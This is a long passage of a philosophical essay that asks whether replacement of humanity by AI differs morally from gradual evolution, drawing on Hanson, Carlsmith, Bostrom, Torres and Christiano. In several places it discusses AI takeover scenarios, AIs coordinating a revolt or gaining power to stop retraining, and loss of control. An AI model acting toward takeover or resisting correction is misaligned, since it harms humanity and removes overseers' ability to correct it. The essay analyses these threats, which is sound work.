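Other people care about human capacities, such as reasoning, affection and humour, wherever they occur. They would not mind if their descendants looked different, so for them the baseline could be much longer than a million years, say five million. Nearly all of that would be lost if AI successors had none of these capacities, and nothing would be lost if the successors had them to the same degree and for as long. If there were far more such successors, AI would bring a gain. With an even chance of the first two outcomes, the expected loss is about 2.5 million years, regardless of when evolution would have ended the human form.

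Someone who counts only the people now alive would judge an outcome by how many years of life those people lose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts their average remaining life at about 40 years. If AI killed all eight billion of them today, they would lose about 320 billion years in total. They would lose far less if it happened in 2100, because most would already have died and a baby born this year would be 74. If humanity dwindled peacefully because people stopped having children, they might lose nothing. These losses would be the same whether the human form would otherwise have lasted a thousand years or a billion.

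| What someone values | Without AI | If AI ends the human form in 2100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human form | 1,000,000 more years | 74 more years | 999,926 years, or about half as much if its value would have faded steadily |
| Human capacities in any being | As long as people's descendants keep them | As long as AIs have them, if they ever do | Anything from millions of years to a gain |
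| The people now alive | About 40 more years each | The same, except for those whom AI kills | Whatever years those people would still have had |

Most people probably care about all three to some degree, so for them the prospect of evolutionary change would reduce only one part of the loss.

### What if the human form would end sooner?

The million-year figure assumes that technology doesn't change, but the inevitability version should compare AI with what would happen without it. People might edit their children's genes until the present form disappeared in, say, 2400. If AI ended the form in 2100 instead, someone who values it would lose only 300 years of it, and they would lose nothing if gene editing would have ended it in 2100 anyway. The inevitability version is most persuasive in cases like these, but it then relies on gene editing rather than evolution.

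Nobody knows whether people would choose to change themselves that much. If the human form has an even chance of ending in 2400 or lasting a million years, the expected loss is about 500,000 years. A small chance of a very long future raises the average a lot, so even if the chance of lasting a million years is only 1%, the expected loss is about 10,300 years, roughly twice the time since writing was invented.

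Dangers other than AI also shorten the time humanity's present form could be expected to last. If those dangers posed a 1% risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years. The loss from AI-driven change would be small only if it were nearly certain that humanity's present form would end soon anyway.

Someone might instead discount the future, giving later benefits less weight. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, about 48% of the value of an endless human future comes after 2100, and practically none of it comes after the next million years. Discounting therefore shrinks the loss from AI, but it also makes the eventual effects of evolution irrelevant.

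Believing that humanity will end soon can also change how people behave. In the models in *The Paradox of Doom*, extinction risk always makes people more impatient. Having children can partly make up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk that everyone dies. People who expect extinction soon may therefore prefer to spend now, which leaves less for preventing it. This may explain why some people give up, though it doesn't justify it.

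### When mortality counts in favour of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

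In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it went well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

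Bostrom's argument is better than the inevitability version because it compares two courses, rather than only pointing out that one of them ends. But the 1,400 years count only if people alive today live to enjoy them, so the argument does not support replacing humanity with AI. Life expectancy is also a questionable guide to such a gamble. At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, and many would rather have 40 years for certain.

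Bostrom's more detailed models allow for this and for progress in safety research. In many of them, the best course is to build the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. He notes that when he included them in earlier work, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

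### Hanson's parity argument

The parity version depends only on whether equal changes deserve equal judgement, not on how long the human form would last. Robin Hanson has argued for it for more than a decade. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about the dangers of AI, he argued that the danger had little to do with machines. Human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Older people therefore spend more of their lives alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Hanson sees fear of AI as a new form of this conflict.

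By 2023 he was basing the argument on three assumptions:

1. Anthropology shows that human cultures can vary enormously.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

The third assumption is the boldest. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson explained his view. Hanson estimates that 20,000 years ago the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years. A few centuries ago it doubled about every 1,000 years, and today it doubles about every 15. Growth fifty times faster than today's would double the economy in under four months. Both earlier jumps in the growth rate were larger than fiftyfold, but two jumps are little evidence for a third.

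If all three assumptions are right, people's descendants will soon have very different values. Hanson calls them "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems whose goals don't match what people want. These descendants might live alongside people born today and be far more powerful than them.

Hanson compares this future with a familiar story in which one AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He finds three differences. The AI is made of metal instead of flesh, which he doubts matters much. It changes much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needed. In the ordinary future, older people might retire and live off their investments. But Hanson doesn't think they could rely on that if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's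 pace.

### Does the case against AI prove too much?

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his summary, they argue that how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce creatures who enjoy sucralose, an artificial sweetener. An AI could likewise end up wanting something strange, and killing people would help it get most of the things it might want. They also argue that minds that feel joy are rare among possible minds, so a future run by AI would probably contain little of value.

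He objects that this proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. His objection runs:

1. Selection or training will change all our descendants, including biological ones.
2. If selection and training reveal so little about later wants, nobody can predict what these changed descendants will want.
3. Divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them". By the book's reasoning, "they" will probably kill "us", and neither group will feel joy.
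4. Humanity would therefore have to stop its descendants from changing, whether or not it built AI.

Since few people accept step 4, Hanson concludes that something is wrong with the original case. He doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence AI only at the start. People might instead watch what AIs do over a long period and reward the behaviour they like.

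The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks we can predict nothing from training. But someone can worry about AI while claiming only that such predictions are unreliable, and they may be less reliable for AIs than for children, whose brains closely resemble their parents'.

Readers of Hanson's article disagreed about how much of human behaviour anyone could have predicted. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable because brains detect useful things, such as nourishing food, by checking a few features, and new things with those features will also appeal to them. Erich Grunewald replied that this can't explain more complicated behaviour, such as poetry, chess or life in a monastery. If Lieder is right, engineers could anticipate many of the ways in which training might go wrong, whereas Grunewald's view implies that they can expect surprises without knowing what those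 will be.

A commenter on the original post of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* rejected Hanson's comparison, arguing that random changes to an engine's blueprint will probably ruin the engine, but an engineer could still improve it. On this view, the danger comes from change that nobody directs, and it would apply to human descendants as well. Step 4 would then be too strong, because people could guide change without stopping it.

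### How much does slow evolution add?

Hanson uses cultural change as his baseline. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he describes AIs as humanity's descendants and says that for at least ten thousand years, culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has.

Hanson expects cultures to be transformed within a century. Even at the pace of the clearest trends in ancient DNA, a trait would shift by only a hundredth of a standard deviation in that time, so long-run evolution gives almost no support to his claim that people's descendants will soon be unaligned.

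Slow evolution may even count against that claim, because brains that hardly change could keep values from moving very far. Some evidence for this comes from Hanson himself, who thinks farming societies taught people to respect hierarchy and authority, which didn't come naturally to their hunter-gatherer ancestors. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, he argues that greater wealth, health and peace have since let people drift back towards hunter-gatherer attitudes, which their DNA still makes feel more natural. If thousands of years of farming didn't remove those inclinations, culture is less free to reshape people than his first assumption suggests.

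Evolution does give us reason to doubt that biology will keep human values fixed for ever. Over a million years, selection could alter the genes that influence temperament, affection or ambition. In *Earth*, Hanson accepts that evolution will go on changing his own descendants, "including as needed their values".

Hanson's more recent views also make ordinary cultural change a worse example for the parity version. He now believes modern culture is drifting in ways that make societies less able to survive, because competition between cultures has become too weak to correct their mistakes. Much of what people cherish could be lost, and isolated groups with large families, such as the Amish, might replace today's civilisation. Someone who expects this can't use cultural change as proof that large changes in values are harmless. Hanson's remedy is to let capitalism shape more of life, and he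 hopes AI will speed this up because companies own and design it. This separate argument for AI depends on whether more competition would produce a future worth having.

### Does biology limit human values?

The AI researcher Katja Grace raised the biological objection with Hanson directly. In Lantz's paraphrase, she suggests that an AI could have any values, but people couldn't because they are a particular kind of biological creature. She also thinks that the values people hold as means to something else change a lot, while deeper ones, such as wanting to experience happiness, change much less.

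Hanson replies that anthropology shows how flexible people are, and that ancient people cared less about happiness than people do today. But the people in all the cultures that anthropologists have studied have very similar brains, so the variety among those cultures doesn't show that people are flexible enough to value just anything.

In another of the conversations, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made a similar point, telling Hanson that he would be mostly content if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC filled the galaxy. He wouldn't share those values, but he could accept them, as he could those of most past societies. When Hanson asked whether most random futures should then be good too, Mowshowitz said his confidence came from the way physical human beings work. Earlier in the conversation, Hanson had listed modern attitudes that ancient people would dislike, including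 neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and putting romance before family duty. These are serious disagreements, though both sides would still have families and understand what they disagreed about. A reader of Hanson's 2012 comment contrasted such differences with wanting to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

Hanson also doubts that people know which of their values are the deep ones. Someone may be unable to tell whether they want money so that others will like them, or want to be liked because it helps them make money. He asks how people so unsure of their own values can tell that an AI has the wrong ones. Grace answers that she doesn't need a complete list of her values. She is confident that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about. That seems right, since people can recognise a clear case of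 something without being able to define it.

Hanson thinks people could avoid that outcome cheaply by making AIs conscious. He guesses that customers would pay at least 5% more for a conscious assistant or cook. Grace suspects that many would prefer one that wasn't conscious. Even if Hanson is right about demand, nobody yet knows how to verify a maker's claim that its product is conscious.

Hanson asks how broadly people should describe what they want to preserve. Someone who loves a hip hop song might accept its disappearance if hip hop survived, or accept the end of hip hop if music survived. They might even give up music for some other complex, skilful activity that people enjoyed. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Her answer doesn't settle how broad the description should be, which matters for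 anyone who values human capacities wherever they occur. The more broadly they describe those capacities, the more likely AIs are to have them, and the smaller the loss will seem.

Hanson expects AIs to inherit many human values, because products that behave as if they had those values will sell best. He says children acquire values in a similar way, by growing up under pressure to act on them. Readers of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* disagreed about this comparison. One argued that raising children mostly works because the structure and growth of the human brain limit what they learn, and that an AI without those limits could turn out very different. Another replied that imitation seems to work to some extent for today's language models, and that the dispute is over whether training can give AIs similar values at all.

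Biology thus gives some reason to trust human descendants more than AIs over the next few centuries, when brains will change little unless people edit them. That reason weakens over longer periods. But if the parity version relies on changes that would take evolution a million years, its defenders have to explain why people should accept equal changes within a lifetime.

### Carlsmith's reply: steer human change too

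Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. AIs are not more likely to do or have any of these things.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

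Hanson supports the second step by arguing that critics underestimate how much AIs will resemble today's people and overestimate how much future humans will. Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more support, because an AI could learn to do a human job without acquiring human values, and laws might not restrain AIs that held most of the world's military power.

Carlsmith asks what would follow if Hanson were right and human values would drift, even without AI, until people were as alien as a "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips. He answers that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human change as well as change through AI. Similarly, a town that finds both of its wells poisoned should clean both, because the discovery doesn't make the water in either one safer to drink.

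This is a strong reply to the parity version. Parity requires people to judge equal changes equally, which they can do by accepting both or by resisting both. Hanson's charge that the case against AI proves too much works only against people who are confident that undirected human change would be acceptable. Someone who thinks such change could be disastrous can accept the comparison and worry more about human descendants without worrying any less about AI.

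Hanson's best counterexample is that most people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on later generations. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, since almost any successors would be glad they came to exist with the values they have. He would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve after hearing the reasons for the change. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have persuaded him that it was wrong, abolition was an improvement by his own standards.

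Hanson can't easily rely on that answer, because he thinks arguments have had little to do with how values changed. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by the modern world even after careful reflection. If people today left their descendants as free as the Greeks left theirs, those descendants might create a world that people today would find just as horrifying. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. But if they would be less horrified, there is less evidence that human values drift without limit.

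### What steering would cost

Steering can still let values change. Carlsmith wants to allow moral progress that people would endorse on reflection, and to prevent value drift, which they wouldn't endorse. Telling the two apart would be difficult, and whoever was in charge would be tempted to treat every disagreement as drift.

Hanson calls people who want thorough control over future values "value totalitarians". In his 2012 comment, he warned that they would have to stop every team that might create descendants with unapproved values, though he conceded their approach deserved consideration. He also fears that a cautious civilisation would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. In his conversation with Grace, he compared controlling AI's future to deciding in 1960 what all later computers could be like.

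Carlsmith shares some of this unease. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), he separates two problems. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so an agreement could help everyone. An agreement wouldn't work with "locusts", his term for beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, because they would gain nothing by slowing down. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The usual solution is to stop such beings from arising or becoming powerful, which Carlsmith compares to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

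He is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and compete with one another, and that intelligence might make them conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, even though such limits risk tyranny and stagnation.

Delay is a milder option than permanent control. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests spending more than the next ten years, out of a possible billion, working out which changes in values would be good. Even a century would be only a ten-millionth of a billion years. Delay could matter much more to people now alive, because many of them might die waiting for cures that AI could have found. Hanson also doubts that delay would make much difference in the long run, because people learn about a technology mainly by using it. This is a good objection to simply waiting,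 but a weaker one to slowing down while people keep building and studying systems they can still correct.

AI may also be easier to steer than human culture. A reader of Hanson's article quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares present AI systems to domesticated dogs because people decide which ones to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. No one has comparable control over what the next generation of humans will value, and few people would want anyone to have it. Someone who finds steering human culture oppressive could therefore still favour steering AI, at least while people choose which systems to build.

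## Which differences between evolving and being replaced by AI matter?

According to the parity version, people should judge equal changes equally. An opponent can accept this and still object to AI if the change it brings differs from evolution in a way that matters. The two differ in many ways, but many differences between events have no moral importance, such as whether a house fire happens on a Tuesday or a Wednesday.

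One can test whether a difference matters in itself by imagining two cases that differ only in that respect. If one seems worse, the difference probably does matter in itself. A difference that fails this test can still matter because of its effects. A locked door, for instance, doesn't affect the people in a house until they need to escape a fire.

### Harm to people now alive

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines several ways a superintelligence might end humanity. It might persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that the last people die of old age about 120 years later. Or it might kill more than eight billion people in an attack with drones and engineered germs. Both would end humanity, but only the attack would make people die early and against their will. Torres is sceptical of predictions that AI will kill everyone,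 and uses the cases only to find out what people object to.

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the situation afterwards. Someone can fear one without the other, just as someone can fear dying but not being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or die early. Beyond that, Torres sorts opinions into three families:

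- People with an equivalence view think extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened.
- People with a further-loss view think humanity's absence afterwards is bad as well, because there would be no more happiness, art or science, for example. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
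- Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, usually because of the suffering in human lives or the damage people do to nature. Most of them still condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar accepts a "dying-extinction" through childlessness but rejects a "killing-extinction".

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the last 1% is 80 million. On an equivalence view, killing them too makes the war worse by 80 million deaths. Parfit thought killing them made it enormously worse, because nobody would be left to have children. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years, which is about six million future people for each of the 80 million killed.

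People in all three families can accept the gradual end of the human form through evolution and still condemn an AI that kills everyone. Evolution has always involved early deaths, but losing the human form would not add to them. The last people whom biologists would call *Homo sapiens* would have children much like themselves and die of the usual causes. Someone with an equivalence view needs no further reason to accept this ending. Someone with a further-loss view has a second reason, which is that happiness, art and science might continue among the descendants. Pro-extinctionists would gain little because the descendants would still suffer, but that gives them no reason to prefer a massacre.

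Harm therefore passes the test on nearly every view, and it is enough to defeat the parity version wherever AI would kill people. But it doesn't count against a peaceful replacement. Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, thinks people with that view would accept extinction if good arguments persuaded everyone not to have children and nobody was forced.

Even a peaceful end to humanity could be hard on the last generation. Its members couldn't take comfort, as people in an ordinary disaster can, in knowing that the world isn't ending. Benatar thinks their lives might be so miserable that having a few more children to ease the decline could be justified. Evolution doesn't create this problem, because a lineage that evolves without dying out has no last generation.

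### Speed

A million years of evolution would take about 36,000 human generations, while AI could act within one. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world and nobody could stop them. He said the odds were something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

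People could survive an AI takeover, so it is different from replacement. Christiano still thinks it reasonably likely that many would die. Three years is about a tenth of a human generation.

But speed does not seem to matter in itself. Imagine a planet inhabited only by conscious digital people, whose values change greatly over 1,000 generations. A slow computer would run their history in 28,000 years, and a fast one in 28. They would all have the same experiences either way, and nobody else would be there to notice the difference, so it is hard to see how the fast history could be worse.

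In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson doubts that clock time matters compared with how quickly the creatures involved experience events. But clock time does matter if ordinary people live on the same planet, because they are also among the creatures involved and their lives would still pass at the usual speed. With the slow computer, a woman would see almost no change in her digital neighbours during her life, while with the fast one, by the age of 28 she would live among beings a thousand generations removed from those she knew as a baby.

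The faster side also has an advantage. Torres describes a hypothetical superintelligence that processes information millions of times faster than a human brain. At a million times human speed, such a system would have the equivalent of 58 days to think in the five seconds someone needs to reach for a plug.

Speed therefore fails the test, but it makes other differences larger. Fast change is more likely to harm people now alive, and it leaves them less time to notice and correct mistakes. Hanson's own 2012 argument that faster change creates more conflict between generations is also about these effects.

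### Descent through parents and children

In Quillette, Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants", though most people would say that humanity's evolved descendants would be its children and AIs would not. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defends the literal claim by arguing that, in the general theory of natural selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist, which tend to cause more of the same kind. Copying DNA is only one way of doing this. A teacher whose pupils take up her habits has cultural descendants, and AIs learn much of what they know from human culture.

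Hanson says evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear AI wrongly see it as a rival. He compares them to someone who would ban leaving Earth in case people in space one day became more powerful than those who stayed behind.

Hanson's definition of descendants is broad. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks others along, he accepts that the moving pebbles are technically that person's descendants, though poor ones, because they share few features with the person and soon stop. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting inherit many features, need the support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to qualify. But then the case for supporting them rests on these criteria, and descent itself adds little.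 An AI that killed people's children would also fail Hanson's requirement to do little harm to other descendants.

Some of Hanson's readers objected to his definition of "descendants", since biologists normally use the word for offspring. A more important objection was that he hadn't explained why anyone should care about AI descendants. Instinct and tradition lead people to care about their biological descendants, and calling AIs descendants doesn't extend that concern to them. Another reader thought that people love particular people and feel attached to humanity because of traits humans share, and that they rarely value descendants simply for being descendants.

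Hanson also points out that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants. That explains why people have such feelings, but it doesn't create a duty.

To test whether descent matters on its own, suppose two spaceships carry babies to different planets. One ship's babies came from embryos donated by human couples. For the other, a laboratory wrote each baby's DNA without copying anyone's and produced ordinary healthy children. Both groups grow up with the same care and books. The colony of laboratory-made children doesn't seem to be a worse future, and most people already think adopted children belong fully to their families.

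Descent still matters to people who value an unbroken chain of parents and children for its own sake. For others, permission may matter more. Parents would have a grievance if a stranger or their own daughter seized the family bakery, but not if they had sold it to the stranger.

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that descendants have always become more powerful than their ancestors, adopted different values and won most of the conflicts between them, yet ancestors made great sacrifices to help them. He expects AIs to continue this pattern and says that preventing it would take unprecedented power over descendants. But younger people have mostly prevailed by outliving older people, whom they often looked after. AIs that killed the older generation would break with that pattern.

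### What successors inherit in mind and values

Suppose two AI civilisations are equally conscious and equally happy. In one, the AIs have friendships, tell jokes, compose music and investigate the universe. In the other, they get all their happiness from counting grains of sand. Someone who thinks only happiness matters has no reason to prefer either, but most people would think the second future is worse. Anyone who values friendship, knowledge or beauty as well as happiness therefore has reason to care what successors inherit.

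Hanson thinks AIs will do well by this standard. He writes in Quillette that people are already teaching them to express and value awe, laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and that AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a threat because it is different.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that some differences do justify fear. Parents are right, for example, to keep their children away from someone who enjoys murder. He adds that the people most worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, object to the values AIs may have rather than to silicon, and would care about the welfare of a happy machine. Hanson expects AIs to form a varied and interesting world, but he rarely says how alien their values would have to be before he objected. Carlsmith asks whether a world full of many kinds of office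 supplies would be much better than one full of paperclips.

Evolution doesn't guarantee good values either, but people already have friendship and humour, and their descendants will keep both unless something takes them away. AIs must first acquire these traits. Training on human writing may help, but an AI could learn to write a touching letter to a friend without caring about anyone.

Children have long enjoyed life without anyone designing them to, but AIs may enjoy it only if someone deliberately designs them to. A reader of Hanson's article on Yudkowsky and Soares makes the broader claim that good things will last only if beings who enjoy life deliberately create others who enjoy it.

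### Conscious successors and the asteroid

Suppose two AI civilisations behave identically, but only one is conscious. The other is Bostrom's uninhabited society, in which nobody experiences anything. If a future has value only when someone experiences it, that society is worth nothing, however much it builds. For people with further-loss views of this kind, consciousness may be the most important difference. It matters less on an equivalence view, which judges humanity's extinction by the harm done to those who go through it.

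In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that the worry about losing consciousness applies to people too. Nobody knows which physical systems are conscious, he says, so changing human bodies has always carried some risk of losing consciousness, and larger changes carry a larger risk. But the risk from evolution seems small. People judge that others are conscious partly because their brains are alike, and people in a million years would probably still have brains much like today's. Machines lack that similarity, so an AI's behavior is weaker evidence that it is conscious.

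Whether successors are conscious also affects how AI compares with other dangers. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs might carry one on. Suppose everyone dies on the same day and in the same way, either because of an asteroid or because of an AI whose successors live happily. The victims lose just as much in both cases. But someone who cares about the total happiness in the universe should think the asteroid far worse, so they can't simply apply the usual argument against extinction to AI.

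Defenders of AI successors can add that every generation dies and leaves the world to others. If it is acceptable for different people to replace everyone alive today by 2150, they see no reason to object to machines doing so. On this view, objecting to successors just because they are machines is a prejudice in favour of one's own species. The comparison works for a peaceful succession but not for one in which AI kills people, since children don't normally kill their parents.

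The total also depends heavily on guesses. Suppose humanity would otherwise have had 1 unit of happiness, and AIs would be 100 times as numerous as people, with a 10% chance of being conscious and as happy as people would have been. The expected value of their future is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. But if there is also a 10% chance that they would be conscious and equally miserable, the expected value falls to zero. If misery were more likely than happiness, human extinction by asteroid would be better than replacement by AI. Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures, although people do know that human lives can be worth living.

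Definitions can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to humans'. As Torres notes, AIs could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction" under these definitions, so two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things.

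The table applies the three families of view to five outcomes. The version of the further-loss view used here values conscious, flourishing lives of any kind.

| Outcome | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human form gradually evolves into another | Not bad | Not bad if descendants flourish | Little or no improvement |
| People choose to have no children, and happy AIs carry on | Not bad | Perhaps no loss | Better, if the AIs don't suffer or do damage |
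| People choose to have no children, and only unconscious machines remain | Not bad | Very bad | Better, if the machines do no damage |
| AIs kill everyone, and happy AIs carry on | Very bad | Very bad for the victims, though the future may have great value | Killing is very bad, but the situation afterwards may be better |
| AIs kill everyone, and only unconscious machines remain | Very bad | Worst of all | Killing is very bad, but the situation afterwards may be better |

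### Whether anyone is responsible

Responsibility matters to whether an act is wrong, but not to how bad the result is. For example, heavy rain might cause a landslide that kills people in a village. In another valley, a mining company might pile waste above a similar village despite warnings, and the waste might slide down and kill the same number of people. The two disasters are equally bad, although only the company has done something wrong.

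This separates evolution from AI for anyone who believes that people have rights or duties beyond producing the best outcome. Torres cites Finneron-Burns on one such theory, contractualism, under which an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns argues that letting humanity die out would not be wrong if nobody now alive had their interests harmed against their will. Gradual evolution and voluntary childlessness could meet that condition, but a company gambling with everyone's life would not.

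Some people close to the industry think it is taking such a gamble. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he said he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

The contrast between evolving and being replaced by AI weakens once people can influence evolution. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. A bystander can divert it towards another button, which will create Bill, who follows moral rules. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Sally, because she doesn't exist yet. But because the bystander can move the boulder, leaving it alone is also a choice. Similarly, people who can edit genes share some responsibility for what they leave unedited,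 whereas nobody in 1800 could have been responsible for the direction of human evolution.

Carlsmith adds that today's AI training is more morally troubling than diverting the boulder. Training doesn't create a finished mind from nothing, so it raises more serious worries about brainwashing. If AIs are conscious, their makers may have duties to them as well as to the people those makers put at risk.

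### Whether people can still correct the course

The ability to correct a mistake matters on any view on which a change could turn out badly, because it protects against being wrong. For example, two towns might plant the same new variety of wheat, with one storing seed from the old variety and the other burning it. If the new wheat thrives, both towns will do equally well, but until they know it will, the town with the stored seed is safer.

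The ability to repair mistakes matters more when a change takes more steps. Suppose a long change takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake. If nobody can repair mistakes, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If people notice and repair nine mistakes out of ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

Evolution gives people plenty of time to correct harmful changes, though they may not use it. If a harmful genetic trend takes thousands of years, people have many chances to change their customs or develop a treatment.

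AI may leave people fewer chances to correct mistakes than evolution does. In his September statement, quoted by Gibbs, Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He told Patel that developers might lose a great deal by slowing down once AI was improving rapidly, partly because someone could steal the most powerful systems while their makers held them back. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong. In Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

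Hanson thinks control could last longer, and a reader of Carlsmith's essay gives a reason why it might. Clever people could join forces against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AIs may not unite against humanity either. An AI that planned a revolt would risk exposure every time it asked another to join, and AIs trained to catch deception might report the plan. Another reader replies that the first is assuming many AIs would already be on humanity's side.

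For now, developers can retrain or withdraw AI systems. The difference from evolution will become much larger if AIs gain enough power to prevent this. In Christiano's description of a takeover, an ordinary person would have as little success stopping the AIs as stopping the US military.

### Why gradual enhancement is closer to evolution

People could use technology to change themselves instead of building separate successors. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that re-engineering humanity into a new posthuman species would also be a way for *Homo sapiens* to go extinct. Torres therefore classifies some people who call for such changes as pro-extinctionists, even though they say they want humanity to survive. The label is accurate if "humanity" means the present species, but it groups very different events together, as the table shows.

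| Feature | Evolution | Gradual enhancement | Replacement by AI | Who has reason to care about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people now alive | None from the change of form | Little, if people choose it freely | From none to everyone's death | Nearly everyone |
| Speed | Thousands of generations | A few generations or more | Perhaps a few years | Everyone, but only because of its effects |
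| Descent through parents and children | Yes | Yes | No | People who value lineage for its own sake |
| Human-like minds and values | Probably, for a long time | Probably, at least at first | Unknown | People who value more than happiness |
| Consciousness | Almost certain | Very likely in a biological brain | Unknown | People who value future experiences |
| Someone responsible | Hardly anyone, without new technology | Parents, doctors and governments | Developers and governments | People who think acts can be wrong apart from their results |
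| Chance to correct mistakes | Many generations | Good, if changes are small | Perhaps none after a takeover | Everyone |

The parity version is therefore much stronger for gradual enhancement than for replacement. Suppose parents edit their children's genes a little in each generation, and after 20 generations nobody has the present human form. Every child still has parents and a human-like brain, and a generation that regretted an edit could try to reverse it in its own children. Someone who would accept the same result from evolution could object that the change was too fast or that people chose it. But neither objection is strong if the change harms nobody and people can still correct it.

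Whether people would choose enhancement freely is less certain. If most parents edited their children to learn faster, others might feel they had to do the same or see their children fail at school and work. People who refused might end up poor and powerless. This would be harmful and would make enhancement more like a hostile takeover, although laws could protect those who refused.

At the other extreme, AIs could replace humanity peacefully after people freely stopped having children. No one would be killed, so someone with an equivalence view could accept this, as they could accept evolution. Someone with a further-loss view would first need to know whether the AIs were conscious and what they cared about. If the AIs had rich, happy lives, the remaining objections would come mainly from people who value the human lineage or the human form for its own sake.

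Merging with machines could gradually turn from enhancement into replacement. Suppose a woman has surgeons replace 1% of her original brain with electronics every year for a century. She keeps her family, memories and habits throughout, and no single operation seems to end her life. But if electronics can't support consciousness, her experience might fade while she kept telling her doctors she felt fine. Slowing the operations wouldn't help unless someone could detect the loss. Keeping most of her biological brain would be safer.

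## Should humanists want the human form kept as it is?

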